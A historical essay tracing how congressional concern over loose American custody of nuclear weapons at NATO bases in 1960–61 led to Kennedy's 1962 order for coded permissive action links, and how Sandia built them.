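# Why the United States put coded locks on its nuclear weapons in NATO, 1960–1962

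## The law and the alert forces that put American warheads at allied bases

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed or launched until someone enters the right number. In the papers of 1961 and 1962, it is usually called the "permissive link".

The United States adopted coded locks for the nuclear weapons it kept in Europe for the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). Members of Congress toured allied bases in late 1960 and came home alarmed, and in June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in NATO commands. The people who might misuse a weapon included an allied pilot or officer, an American commander acting without orders, and a disturbed person who could reach a bomb. It is harder to say which of these fears led to the decision. The answer depends largely on who had access to the weapons in 1960 and what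 they could have done with them.

### How NATO came to depend on nuclear weapons

In the autumn of 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower's administration adopted a strategy of responding with nuclear weapons to all but the most minor aggression, with the declared aim of saving money and manpower. The administration extended the policy to NATO late in 1954, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a once-secret account that officials compiled from Pentagon files. The allies had fallen short of their goals for conventional forces, and nuclear weapons would make up the difference. In May 1957 NATO adopted a new strategic concept, MC 14/2, which required its supreme commander to count on using tactical nuclear weapons from the start of a war.

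Once planners assumed that nuclear weapons would be used from the first day of a war, they estimated that they needed far more warheads than the United States had. General James Gavin told hearings of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the nuclear programme, in 1956 and 1957 that the Army needed 151,000 warheads, including 20,000 to support allies. The entire American stockpile in 1959 was 12,305. Gavin also estimated that a typical field army might fire 423 warheads in one day of intense combat.

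In December 1957, soon after the first Soviet satellites were launched, the NATO heads of government met in Paris. They decided to stock American warheads in Europe and to put intermediate-range missiles at the disposal of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), the American general who led NATO's forces there. Their communiqué justified this by saying that the Soviet Union was already giving its own forces the most modern weapons. A State Department witness, Foy Kohler, repeated that reason to Congress in March 1961, in the hearing printed as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation with Italy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (1961). Senator Albert Gore pressed him on it, and the public evidence turned out to be weaker than the communiqué's claim. General Herbert Loper, the Pentagon's assistant for atomic energy, knew that Soviet forces in East Germany had aircraft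 or missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, but not whether the warheads were there too.

### From civilian hands to military ones

American warheads could not have been placed at allied bases under the first Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946, which gave the development, manufacture and custody of nuclear weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency under five commissioners. The armed forces objected almost at once. They argued that a fighting force needs a single chain of command over its men and weapons, and that soldiers could not rely on a bomb they had never handled. The AEC's technical staff replied that the early bombs were too complicated for the military to look after. In July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, Defense Secretary James Forrestal took the dispute to President Harry Truman, who decided in the AEC's favor. By then, American bombers had gone to England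 and West Germany, but their bombs remained in the United States.

The design of those bombs made a gradual retreat possible. The fissile material sat in a capsule separate from the rest of the weapon, and a crew inserted it only before use. A president could therefore send the casing and explosives abroad and keep the capsule in American storage under civilian guard, which is what Truman did for Britain in the summer of 1950. The later steps, as the Department of Defense history sets them out, came quickly:

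- In 1951 Truman transferred a small number of nuclear components to the military, and the weapons went to Guam in June.
- In September 1952 he accepted the principle that the Defense Department should have custody of all stocks overseas.
- In June 1953 Eisenhower approved sending capsules to match the casings already at sea or at bases where the United States needed nobody's consent. By June 1954 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had authority to store complete weapons in West Germany.
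- In August 1955 Eisenhower released most remaining types for dispersal (the placing of weapons at bases near the forces that would use them), but left anything above 600 kilotons, roughly forty Hiroshima bombs, in AEC custody wherever it went.

That last exception put civilian custodians on military bases and warships, where they travelled with the capsules under a cover story. The Joint Chiefs complained of delay. From February 1957 the AEC's custodians at these sites were military officers it had designated, so civilian custody of the largest bombs was mostly a matter of whom an officer reported to. In February 1959 Eisenhower ended this arrangement too by transferring every dispersed weapon to the Defense Department, which left the AEC with only part of the reserve in the United States.

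The growing number of weapons changed the problem as much as their custodians did. The United States had about 13 nuclear weapons in 1947, 1,161 in 1953 and 12,305 in 1959. Figures for individual European countries would show more about the allied bases, but censors blacked them out of the history before its release.

### What the law let an ally have

Under section 91 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the president needed only to sign a directive to move a bomb from the AEC to the Air Force in the interest of national defence. Section 92 made it a crime to hand one to an ally. That section survives, with later additions, in the US Code as *Prohibitions governing atomic weapons*, which bars anyone from transferring, acquiring, possessing, importing or exporting an atomic weapon except as section 91 provides. Congress tightened section 92 in 1958 by adding transfers and receipts in foreign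 commerce, according to the notes in the US Code (2019).

The same 1958 amendment loosened other parts of the law. Under a new section 91c the president could provide allies with certain non-nuclear equipment, and under section 144 he could share more information with them. Congress reserved the closest cooperation for countries that had made "substantial progress" in building their own atomic weapons, which in practice meant Britain. Other allies could make agreements for cooperation under section 144b.

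Such an agreement covered the sharing of secret information for four purposes: making defence plans, training troops to use nuclear weapons and to defend against them, judging what an enemy could do, and developing aircraft or missiles that would fit American warheads. Greece, Turkey, West Germany and the Netherlands concluded agreements in 1959. Italy signed in December 1960 and France in July 1961. The terms hardly varied between countries. The French text, printed in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France* (1961), ruled out any transfer of atomic weapons, of their non-nuclear parts, or of nuclear material.

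It did allow the transfer of non-nuclear parts of weapon systems, but not parts of the weapons themselves. Loper explained to the Joint Committee that a part of a system might be the pylon or lug that holds a bomb to an aircraft, a control mechanism in the cockpit, or a dummy bomb for practice. He also said the Italians needed the agreement because their crews could do basic training without one but could not finish until Americans told them how to load the bomb, test it once it was loaded and monitor it in flight. In effect, a section 144b agreement let allied pilots finish training to drop American bombs that they had no right to possess.

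Congress had a say in these agreements through the Joint Committee, which was unusually strong. Its nine senators and nine representatives had their own technical staff and could act on legislation as well as hold hearings. Since 1954 the Defense Department, like the AEC, had been required to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of all its atomic work. Each agreement for cooperation with an ally had to be before the committee for thirty days at first, and for sixty after 1958. During those sixty days, the two houses could block the agreement by a joint vote that the president could not veto.

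The committee's power to be informed was weaker in practice than it looked. James T. Ramey, its executive director, complained in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, written in or soon after March 1960, that the Defense Department reported only what it considered "significant", and only after it had made its final decision. The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, told Loper much the same in public session a year later. Loper replied that the volume of paper was tremendous and somebody had to select from it, and he promised to improve "100 or 500 percent".

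The sixty-day rule also had a gap, because only the agreement for cooperation went to Congress, and that agreement gave an ally information but no warheads. A separate stockpile agreement between the two governments covered the warheads, including who paid for the storage site, who guarded it and how the Americans would release the weapons. Technical arrangements between the two countries' armies or air forces set the working rules. Deployment in support of an allied force was supposed to require all three, plus the president's approval for the dispersal itself. Ramey wondered in print whether the stockpile agreements were bypassing the procedure that Congress had laid down.

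The Act used the word "possession", but everyone had come to describe the arrangement for the weapons in Europe as "custody", a term that does not appear in the Act. The Department of Defense history traces the first use of "custody" to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, when he offered the stockpile to NATO in December 1957. That can only be right for weapons meant for allies, since the AEC and the generals had been fighting over custody for a decade by then. SACEUR's headquarters defined custody as American control of access, such that anyone without authorization would have to use force to get at a weapon or information about it. Nobody specified how much force, so a single sentry would arguably satisfy the definition, while possession in the ordinary sense might require a good deal more. The members of Congress who came to think custody a legal fiction started from that difference.

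### Who held the weapon and who held the carrier

In broad terms, the ally at a NATO site built the storage, housed the Americans and protected the site against enemy troops and saboteurs. An American detachment kept the warheads, while the ally owned and manned the systems that would deliver them.

General Lauris Norstad belonged to both chains of command. He was SACEUR, a NATO post, and also commander-in-chief of American forces in Europe. As SACEUR he drew up the alliance's war plans and decided how ready allied units should be. As American commander he held the warheads, which Washington allocated to him each year. If permission to use them came, he would receive it as SACEUR and then, as American commander, tell the custodial detachments to hand the weapons over. What happened on a given base then depended on how fast he wanted the unit to react.

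The most safeguards applied to units that could expect several hours' warning, mainly ground forces with the Honest John rocket, the Corporal and Lacrosse missiles, or the eight-inch howitzer. In normal times the warheads and shells were stored under American guard, separately from the launchers and guns. In a crisis the American commander could authorize crews to attach the warheads to the missiles, but the American custodian still kept one piece that the weapon needed to detonate. This was the nuclear capsule in older designs and the arming plug in newer "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the nuclear material built in. The custodian inserted the piece only after receiving an order to fire and checking that it was genuine. An ally who wanted to use a sealed-pit weapon without American consent would have had to overpower the guards and find the plug.

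The Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missile was hard to fit into this scheme, because it was useless unless some missiles stood on their launchers with warheads attached. The Defense Department's solution was to have the custodians keep the arming plug and the rocket motor igniters, and control the firing console. A warhead could then sit on a launcher in peacetime without the plug needed to arm it.

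The American custodian had no separately stored warhead or vital part to withhold from Thor and Jupiter, the intermediate-range ballistic missiles considered at the Paris meeting. Their warheads, unlike those of the battlefield rockets, were thermonuclear. Royal Air Force units operated the Thors in Britain. American warheads reached England in October 1958, and crews mated them to missiles in 1959. The Defense Department argued that removing a vital part and storing it separately would take too much time and might make the system less safe. The safeguard was therefore a dual-key, or "two-key", launch arrangement. An allied officer had one key and the American warhead custodian had another, and the missile could not be launched unless both turned their keys in the launch panel. Several earlier steps in the countdown also required the American detachment's knowledge and help.

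The Defense Department conceded that two keys meant joint control of the missile, but maintained that the United States still had full possession of the warhead because the American could stop a launch. The 1978 history was less confident, saying that American custody "hung by the thin thread" of one key. Ramey objected that Defense witnesses had told Congress in 1958 that the nuclear components would stay separate from the aircraft or missile that carried them. He granted that there might be good technical and military reasons to change that. But the Joint Committee had learned of the keys officially only by asking, and the arrangement remained classified "secret" even after newspapers had printed photographs of an American major holding his key in front of the launch panel.

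Fighter-bombers on quick reaction alert had the fewest mechanical controls. Norstad authorized the alert for allies he believed capable of it. Each of their strike squadrons kept two aircraft, F-84Fs or F-100s, loaded with American bombs and ready to take off within fifteen minutes. He could raise the number in a period of tension. The Defense Department reasoned that a well-trained allied squadron should be able to keep roughly the same readiness as an American one, which it could not do if its bombs were in a bunker when the alarm sounded.

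The aircraft belonged to the ally, and an allied pilot would fly it. The rules required an American custodian to keep the bomb under his control until SACEUR released it, and barred any flight before then. The aircraft had no second key. Department policy called for custodians to hold back one essential component where this would not cause a gross loss of readiness, but the Joint Committee afterwards described the weapons aboard these aircraft as complete. If that is accurate, only an armed American and the pilot's own obedience to orders could prevent an unauthorized take-off. Both types of fighter normally carried one man, so no American would have been aboard in flight.

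It is uncertain when the alert began. One passage of the Department of Defense history has it in place by early 1960, but a few pages later it is still a proposal before the Joint Chiefs. The Joint Committee, writing much closer to the events, dated Norstad's decision to January 1960 and the start of the new procedures to July. Most of the other evidence could fit that sequence, with argument in Washington continuing through the spring and armed aircraft on the runway by summer.

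The Joint Chiefs or SACEUR himself authorized the alert without the specific approval of the Secretary of Defense, on the ground that it followed from what NATO had agreed in Paris. The Joint Committee heard about the procedures after they had taken effect. That autumn it authorized a subcommittee under Holifield to go to Europe and examine the stockpile.

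## The congressional inspection of late 1960

Holifield took four other members of Congress with him: Senator Wallace Bennett and Representatives Wayne Aspinall, Craig Hosmer and Jack Westland. In November and December 1960 they visited more than fifteen nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. John Graham, one of the AEC's five commissioners, also went, as did an AEC staff member and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who advised the committee.

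The party saw things at the sites that much of the government had not seen. The State Department had to defend the stockpile arrangements in Congress, but its proposal to send its own officer, John Millar, to inspect the sites was refused. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes the episode in a commentary that OpEdNews reprinted as *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*. The Archive also quotes J. H. Pender, a State Department lawyer, who warned on 28 February 1961 that the committee's members had "first-hand knowledge of actual practices at the deployment sites" and would probably question the department's witnesses about them.

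### A report for a new president

Holifield wrote to Kennedy about the trip on 15 February 1961, less than four weeks into Kennedy's presidency, on the letterhead of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961). Without waiting for the committee to organize itself for the new Congress, he sent the study informally, with the unanimous endorsement of the five travellers but no vote of the full membership. Kennedy had already ordered a Defense Department review of the same questions and asked a group under Dean Acheson, the former Secretary of State, to look into them further, and Holifield wanted the reviewers to have the study. He added that members, senior staff and consultants from the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories had gone through the text word by word, and that Graham had reviewed it.

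The letter enclosed only the "summary portion" of the study, and Holifield's page references run to page 62. It is unclear whether the government has released the full study, and a complete public copy is hard to find. The committee reviewed the findings in closed hearings in 1961, and redacted transcripts are available through a commercial database. The catalogue entry for one morning session, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *U.S. and NATO Nuclear Weapon Arrangements* (1961), lists four attached committee papers only by number, so the study may or may not be among them. Members continued the review in an afternoon session under the same title.

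Two documents from February 1961 describe the study's contents. One is Holifield's letter to Kennedy, which directs him to the passages Holifield thought most serious. The other is a ten-page summary and commentary from the State Department's Office of Special Assistant to the Secretary for Atomic Energy Matters (1961). It is misdated 11 September 1961, but its author wrote that the study had reached the Secretary of State "last week", which places it in February. He did not much like the study and had reason to make it sound extreme, but his account agrees with Holifield's on the points they both mention.

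### What the subcommittee reported

The study opened with three pages on the possible consequences of an accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation in the NATO system. Holifield told Kennedy that all the operating problems were serious, and singled out the Jupiter bases and the dangers of what he called the "fictional" custody system. The United States officially held every weapon until war came, but the subcommittee believed that at some sites it effectively shared possession with the host country. The members doubted that the alert procedures were lawful and wanted the administration to bring the matter to Congress as an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act. They listed six possible arrangements, from complete American possession to the outright transfer of weapons to individual allies.

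Holifield had visited a Jupiter base in Italy and thought it highly vulnerable. The study suggested measures against sabotage and new ways of shielding the missiles. In Turkey, five Jupiter sites with a total of fifteen missiles had been proposed but not yet built. The subcommittee opposed building them because of their exposure and Turkish politics, and suggested giving NATO the submarine-launched Polaris missile instead.

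There were also too few Americans at the sites. The study called for at least two American custodial guards with every weapon in transit, whatever escort the host government supplied. The Special Assistant's office said this was to protect information about weapon design, so the worry was that an ally or a spy might learn how a bomb worked, rather than set one off. Holifield had complained more generally of "insufficient custodians" on 6 January, when he asked the outgoing administration to hold back its agreement with Italy. Eisenhower sent the agreement to Congress anyway on 17 January.

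Some of the lines that would carry Norstad's release order were poor. In September 1962, at a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to succeed Norstad, that one base had relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris. The study recommended two complete communications networks, one American and one for NATO, so that political hesitation in an emergency would not confuse the orders.

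The subcommittee recommended that American units have their own vehicles to evacuate warheads and their own means of destroying them. It thought accidents were becoming more likely and wanted more Americans trained to handle nuclear material after one. It also wanted training manuals in the languages of the allied crews.

The recommendation that led to the coded lock was brief. In the State Department's summary, the subcommittee proposed "new means of arming and disarming weapons" to prevent misuse. Holifield mentioned suggestions that could make the weapons "much safer against accidents or unauthorized use". By September 1962 he was calling this a recommendation for electronic devices, and he said Agnew had raised the idea in connection with the trip. The committee had also asked Agnew and another consultant, John Foster, to look into such devices during 1960.

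Holifield did not say in his letter whose unauthorized use he had in mind. The evidence points towards the allies. According to the State Department's summary, the subcommittee considered all the operational problems in light of the NATO countries' political and economic instability, and Holifield's January complaints included the chance of a coup in Italy. But a new way of arming a bomb would also have hindered an American who wanted to misuse one, and neither document rules out that he had Americans in mind too.

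### Why a pilot could have left with a working bomb

The alert aircraft were the main evidence for the word "fictional." The fullest description of them dates from April 1962, when Pender finally visited the bases as a State Department observer on a joint survey by the AEC and the Defense Department. His report, *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), describes a German Air Force base where F-84 fighter-bombers stood alert with the Mark 7 bomb. AEC officials who had seen the sites about a year earlier told the survey party that conditions had improved, so the arrangements in 1960 were probably no stricter than those Pender saw.

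The Mark 7 had a separable nuclear capsule, and storing it apart from the bomb could have been the safeguard. In January 1958 General Loper had told the Joint Committee in closed session that allies would have their bombs loaded and "all ready to go, with one exception", the nuclear component, which the United States would keep until the president authorized its release. That promise was hard to keep when aircraft had to leave within fifteen minutes. Censors have cut part of Pender's discussion, but the trouble seems to have been that a crew on the pad might not manage to insert the capsule in time at night or in bad weather.

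American technicians therefore made the last adjustments to the bomb before the alert began, when crews changed the alert aircraft. They worked behind a screen so that the Germans could not see what they did. The aircraft then went to its pad. Pender wrote that nobody had to do anything more to the bomb until the pilot performed the final arming in the air.

The pilot waited in a small building inside a fenced area that the Germans controlled. German guards checked papers at the gate. Pender's party, which included AEC and Pentagon officials, could enter only because the German base commander had received permission the day before. A pilot who set out without orders would have had to get past guards from his own air force. If a German headquarters had decided to act alone and given him the order, those guards might have helped him.

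One American custodian, armed with a pistol, stood with each aircraft in an open-ended shelter shaped like an igloo. A German guard with a machine pistol stood almost beside him. The custodian had orders to fire only to defend his own life or if the Germans asked him to. An American officer in the alert building had a line to the command post and could have raised the alarm, but the troops who would have responded were also German.

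A circle painted on the pavement around each aircraft marked a zone that nobody was to enter alone. The planners had meant two Americans to watch each other there, to guard against mistakes and tampering with the weapon. In practice, the American's partner was the German guard. The rule could still stop a single disturbed man of either nationality. But if a pilot and a guard acted together, only the American custodian was left to stop them, and he would have to decide whether his orders let him shoot.

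A pilot with the right training in a single-seat aircraft could arm the bomb without a code, a second key or a signal from the ground. Norstad's release order mattered only because people were supposed to wait for it. The aircraft evidently had no device under exclusive American control to prevent take-off. Pender thought each should have one until permissive links were ready, and that the custodians should at least be genuine guards in the meantime.

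### Agnew's story

Agnew later recalled stopping at an airbase in late 1960 and noticing that German fighter-bombers were carrying nuclear weapons. In this version of the story, which Gizmodo takes from the National Security Archive, he advised an American guard to "shoot at those things and don't worry about it" if the guard ever became concerned about accidental or improper use.

Jeffrey Lewis gives another version in *Greetings from Los Alamos*, a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk. He had just heard Agnew tell the story at a conference. The post quotes an account by a writer Lewis does not identify, who admits that the details are hazy. In this account, the aircraft was German or Turkish, the pilot was in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, the sentry said he would shoot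 the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

These are other people's retellings of something Agnew said decades afterwards. Lewis, answering a reader, even guessed that the inspection had taken place in the 1950s. The documents support parts of the story:

| Detail in the later accounts | Documents of 1961 and 1962 |
|---|---|
| Agnew was on the inspection | Holifield connected Agnew's proposal for a lock with the trip when he spoke to the Joint Committee in September 1962 |
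| Allied aircraft stood ready with nuclear bombs | Holifield complained in the same session about weapons aboard alert aircraft "sitting on the runway" |
| The aircraft were German | Pender saw German F-84s in April 1962; the two documents of February 1961 do not name the country |
| The aircraft may have been Turkish | No support; the February 1961 documents discuss Turkey for its proposed Jupiter sites |
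| One American sentry guarded the aircraft | Pender found one custodian to each aircraft, with a German guard next to him and an American officer in the alert building |
| The sentry was 18 and carried a carbine | Pender mentions a pistol and gives no age |
| The pilot sat in the cockpit | Pilots at Pender's German base waited in a building nearby |
| Agnew told the sentry to shoot the bomb | Memory only |

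The core of the story is well supported: an allied aircraft, a usable bomb and one American who could do little about it. However, Pender's evidence dates from about sixteen months after the inspection and probably comes from a different base. It makes a German airfield plausible but doesn't show that Agnew was at one. A pilot could also have been in his cockpit in 1960 for a drill, or because that base had different procedures.

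The advice to damage the bomb rather than shoot the pilot made some sense. If the sentry shot the pilot, a complete weapon would remain on an allied base among allied guards, and another pilot could fly it. Damaging the bomb might make it unusable by anyone. The unit that Pender visited had a similar plan for destroying weapons on alert aircraft, which was to puncture the fuel tank and burn the bomb, but this would have taken longer than a sentry had once the engine was running.

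### "What many of them hoped to find"

The State Department appraisal disputed that the subcommittee had gone to Europe with an open mind. It said the members found "what many of them hoped to find", meaning examples to support their existing belief that American custody was loose. According to the appraisal, the Joint Committee had come to see itself as the champion of civilian control and was moving into foreign policy matters that belonged to other committees.

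He was right about the preconceptions. In his 1960 paper, Ramey wrote that the committee's staff already had instructions to study weapons custody. He wrote that certain "fictions" about custody had developed between the AEC and the Defense Department, and asked whether they now extended to foreign countries. The committee's staff was therefore using Holifield's adjective before the inspection began.

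The committee had also spent early 1960 fighting the State Department over the Genie, an air-to-air rocket with a nuclear warhead. The administration wanted to let Britain mount Genies on its interceptors in peacetime, but the committee objected so strongly that the proposal stalled. On 3 February 1960 its chairman at the time, Senator Clinton Anderson, said publicly that officials had promised repeatedly in 1958 that no complete weapon would leave American custody. The five travellers therefore had good reason to check whether those promises had been kept.

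But the State Department also had a position to defend. The Eisenhower administration had resisted the committee's requests to clarify the law, and in December 1960 it told the committee that a bill to permit "joint possession" would limit American freedom of action. A few State Department and embassy staff had seen the intermediate-range missiles, but the department had no general knowledge of the sites to compare with what the members had seen.

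Pender's survey is a better test because he did not start from the committee's side. In August 1961 the State and Defense Departments had defended the arrangements as legal in a joint memorandum, partly by arguing that American personnel controlled access to the weapons. Pender found that they did not control access at the Air Force sites where weapons were already mounted. His conclusions were at least as severe as anything in Holifield's letter. He concluded that allied forces "could easily help themselves" to those weapons, and that American custody of the Jupiter warheads was "essentially symbolic".

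He also found many of the faults the subcommittee had reported. A rifle bullet could puncture a Jupiter, and at one site farmers worked the fields and olive groves almost up to the fence. The new communications system was unfinished. There were not enough aircraft to evacuate all the weapons in Europe at once. At one Jupiter site, an explosive cord had gone off during an inspection and partly dislodged the top of the missile, which held the warhead. Pender thought there was a fair chance that the warhead's conventional explosive would have gone off if the top had fallen to the ground.

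The military had corrected some of the problems by then, which suggests that the complaints had substance. Officers told the survey party that weapons named as hazardous in Holifield's study now had the safety devices it recommended. American custodians were learning the languages of the allies they worked with. Lemnitzer told the Joint Committee that its recommendations had been very helpful, though he was about to take up a new command and had good reason to be gracious to the committee.

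The members applied their conclusion too widely. Holifield told Lemnitzer that "for all practical purposes" custody had passed to friendly nations, and that the United States kept only a token. That was a reasonable description of the alert aircraft and arguably of the Jupiters. It did not fit the Army depots that Pender visited, where warheads stayed in storage behind a fence, Americans controlled the gate, and at least some of the guards had authority to use their weapons against anyone who tried to take a warhead. Later in the session Holifield corrected himself, saying that the United States had in effect transferred possession "in some instances", though not in all.

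He acknowledged that the recent survey showed "great improvement" in security, including more care over the emotional stability and background of the American custodians. But he stood by the legal charge, telling Lemnitzer that most of Congress wrongly believed the government was following the letter and intent of the law. He wanted the law changed if military needs required it. He also pointed out that the committee had issued no press release. This was typical of the committee, and it makes the inspection look less like a bid for attention.

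The State Department's objection is stronger when applied to the study's political judgments. The appraiser sensed an assumption that only Britain could be a reliable partner for land-based nuclear weapons, though Holifield might have disputed that reading. Even so, the members could learn from a tour of fifteen bases who held the keys and how many guards were on duty, but very little about whether the governments of Italy or Turkey would last.

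## How the coded lock worked and how it was built

The engineer who invented the switch inside the coded lock meant it to guard against accidents and did not have allies in mind. He worked at Sandia, the AEC laboratory in Albuquerque that designed the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, and had invented the switch before Agnew left for Europe with Holifield's party.

The fullest open account is Stevens (2001), *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*. "S2C" stands for safety, security and use control, and Stevens defines use control as preventing unauthorized use by someone who has already reached the weapon. He spent most of his career on weapon safety at Sandia but had no part in developing the lock. For its history, he relied on documents, conversations with the people involved, and a classified history that his colleague Gustavus Simmons drafted in 1978.

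### From a safety switch to a lock

By 1960, Sandia had adapted mechanical combination locks to several kinds of nuclear weapon, and according to some later accounts, the military had tried a few of them in Europe in 1959. Such a lock physically covers something, such as a socket or a control panel, until someone sets the right numbers. The work had low priority. Stevens says that Sandia liked to build hardware that proved an idea feasible long before any military user asked for it, and he gives the coded lock as an example.

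The electrical switch had a different origin, in the "environmental sensing devices" that Sandia was fitting to warheads in the late 1950s. These were switches that stayed open until the weapon underwent something that happens only on the way to a target. Sandia National Laboratories' *History of the Mk 49 Warhead* (1968) describes the one in the Jupiter missile's warhead, which engineers began designing in May 1958. It would close only under the deceleration of re-entry into the atmosphere. Until re-entry, the gap in the arming circuit should have prevented a faulty tester, a technician's mistake or a saboteur on the ground from setting off the warhead. The Defense Department wanted the switch put where it would be slow and difficult to reach. The first warheads with the device were ready in October 1959.

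This method did not work for atomic demolition munitions, the charges that troops would place by hand to destroy a bridge or block a pass. These charges are never launched or dropped, so there is no physical event that a switch could use to distinguish use from storage. Donald Wilkes, an engineer in a Sandia group under Robert Stromberg, solved the problem by creating an artificial event, a particular series of electrical pulses sent from outside the weapon. His electromechanical switch sat inside the weapon's case and closed only when it received that series, which would be very unlikely to occur by accident. Stevens calls the series a code, though not in the cryptographic sense, since it concealed no message.

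In 1960 two other Sandia engineers, Leon Smith and Donald Cotter, gave Agnew a routine briefing on new components for electrical safety, evidently including this one. After the European trip, Agnew realized that Sandia's switch could address the Joint Committee's worry about allies having physical hold of American weapons. The switch would stay open until somebody sent it the right signal, so if only Americans had the signal, it mattered less who had the weapon. Agnew, Foster and Cotter then suggested ways to build such a device.

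The switch already existed when these events took place, but their exact order is uncertain. The Joint Committee's 1960 request to Agnew and Foster may have come before the trip. Stevens leaves out the request and says the proposals followed Agnew's return in December. Both accounts could be right if the committee first asked a general question and the trip then gave everyone a reason to press for an answer.

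Its origin also makes the hardware poor evidence of whom anyone feared, because an open circuit works the same way against a German pilot, an American colonel or a technician with a faulty tester.

### The prototype, the committees and the name

The Joint Committee saw a prototype in closed hearings in the spring of 1961. Accounts differ on whether Agnew or Sandia's staff presented it. Cotter and Smith also briefed many civilian and military offices in Washington. Cotter explained how the lock would fit into a weapon system, and Smith explained the device. Their demonstration set, including the controller, electronics and batteries, weighed about 25 pounds, and they carried it as hand luggage on the TWA flight from Albuquerque.

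Meanwhile the Pentagon studied the question three times in a year. Marvin Stern, an official in its research and engineering office, led a committee in the spring of 1961, and Earl Partridge, a retired general, led another that summer. The Defense Atomic Support Agency, which handled nuclear weapons matters for the armed services, ran a third study over the winter. Some of the studies recommended no lock, on the ground that ordinary security was enough.

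According to Stevens, the services insisted during these studies that the device be renamed. Sandia had been calling it a "Prescribed Action Link", and it became a "Permissive Action Link". He presents the change as part of the quarrel between civilian and military interests over control of the weapons.

Other writers disagree about the original name. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) gives it as "Prohibited Action Link". Others use "proscribed", and usually explain that officers disliked a term meaning "forbidden". "Prescribed" has the best support, because it comes from the laboratory that built the device and from someone who had spoken to the builders. It also suits the switch, which needed a signal set in advance. "Proscribed" differs from it by one letter and could easily be a slip that later writers repeated.

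However, Stevens was writing forty years later, and he was not always careful about names. He gives the title of Kennedy's directive as "Permissive Action Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO", but the heading of the directive itself, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), does not include the word "Action". The word "permissive" therefore appears in a document from 1962, while the evidence for "prescribed" comes from a good source written much later.

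### Building it in a hurry

On 26 February 1962, before Kennedy issued his directive, the AEC's director of military application, A. W. Betts, put Sandia in charge of research on what he called command control devices, because most of the proposals involved non-nuclear hardware. Los Alamos and Livermore were to work only on ideas that directly affected the nuclear parts of a weapon, and to pass any others to Sandia as concepts. Betts addressed the order to Foster, then at Livermore, and Sandia's president, Siegmund Schwartz, among others. According to a short biography by Sandia National Laboratories, Schwartz dealt with the White House on the lock's development and its deployment overseas.

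On 24 April, six weeks before the directive, Betts's division asked for a "permissive device" for the Jupiter warhead. According to the 1968 warhead history, Sandia promised to deliver conversion kits by late September, and a joint working group first met on 11 May. The engineers released the design on 25 September, and four days later two warheads had been converted.

The conversion replaced the pack that held the re-entry switch with one that held coded switches, and fitted a new pressure cover. A separate sensing device still guarded against accidents. The change added 12 pounds. It also reduced the warhead's redundancy somewhat, because a fault in any one sensing switch would now disable a whole channel of the circuit.

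Sandia met the date by getting permission to skip normal procedures. The factory worked from development drawings instead of production drawings, and the designers decided whether the parts were acceptable. To compensate, they tested every piece of hardware where they could, rather than a sample. The glossary of the same history defines a "crash program" as one that generally produces lower-quality weapons, or handmade items without full testing, and the first locks might have had these shortcomings.

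Stevens was more impressed. He says kits reached the American Air Force custodians about seven months after the AEC released the money, and calls this a remarkable display of what the weapons complex could do in an emergency. If the money came with Betts's order in February, his figure agrees with the September date. But two warheads were a small start, and probably few of the Jupiters in Italy and Turkey had locks when the Cuban missile crisis began in mid-October.

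Sandia's publications disagree about who deserves credit for the lock. Sandia Lab News (2024) credits a group under Simmons, working on Kennedy's orders to get the weapons in Europe under "positive control". Stevens credits Wilkes with inventing the first-generation switch. Wilkes had it by 1960, before Kennedy took office, so a group formed on Kennedy's orders cannot have invented it, though it may have done much to make it fit for the stockpile. Simmons said that he worked on the program almost night and day for five years, and Stevens associates him with later, better-protected systems. The Sandia fact sheet *A History of Exceptional Service in the National Interest* dates the lock's introduction to 1960, which is about right for the switch but two years too early for a locked weapon.

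### What happened when the custodians entered the number

A nuclear weapon cannot detonate as designed until electricity has passed through its arming circuits and prepared the firing system. The coded switch sat inside the weapon and held those circuits open, so the arming signals could not get through. The weapon could still be moved, loaded and flown.

To unlock a weapon, two custodians connected a portable decoder to it with a cable. They turned knobs on the decoder to enter a four-digit number, and the decoder sent corresponding pulses down the cable to turn small gears and cams inside the switch. If the number was right, the switch took between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes to close. That was fast enough for an aircraft on fifteen-minute alert, provided the number had already arrived. On the Jupiter missile, crews could operate the coded switches remotely before launch.

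Unlocking a weapon returned it to the condition it would have been in without a lock, but did not arm it. A pilot still had to arm his bomb, and a missile warhead still had to go through re-entry before its sensing switches would close.

The code had four digits, each from 0 to 9, so there were 10,000 possible codes. It was "split-knowledge", meaning that each custodian received only two of the digits. To open the lock alone, he had to guess the other two, and his first guess had one chance in 100 of being right.

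Splitting the code protected only against one custodian acting alone, since two who agreed to misuse the weapon could combine their halves. The split also mattered only once the code had reached the base. If a higher headquarters kept all four digits until it received an order to release the weapons, the custodians had no more of the code than a stranger did.

Commanders had to decide who should keep the combination, since the hardware did not determine it. In the memorandum of 29 May 1962 that accompanied the directive, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, wrote that any level of command could hold the combinations and that different weapons could have different ones. If circumstances required, the American custodial officer at the site could have the combination. The weapon would then be as ready as it was without a lock, but no better protected against that officer.

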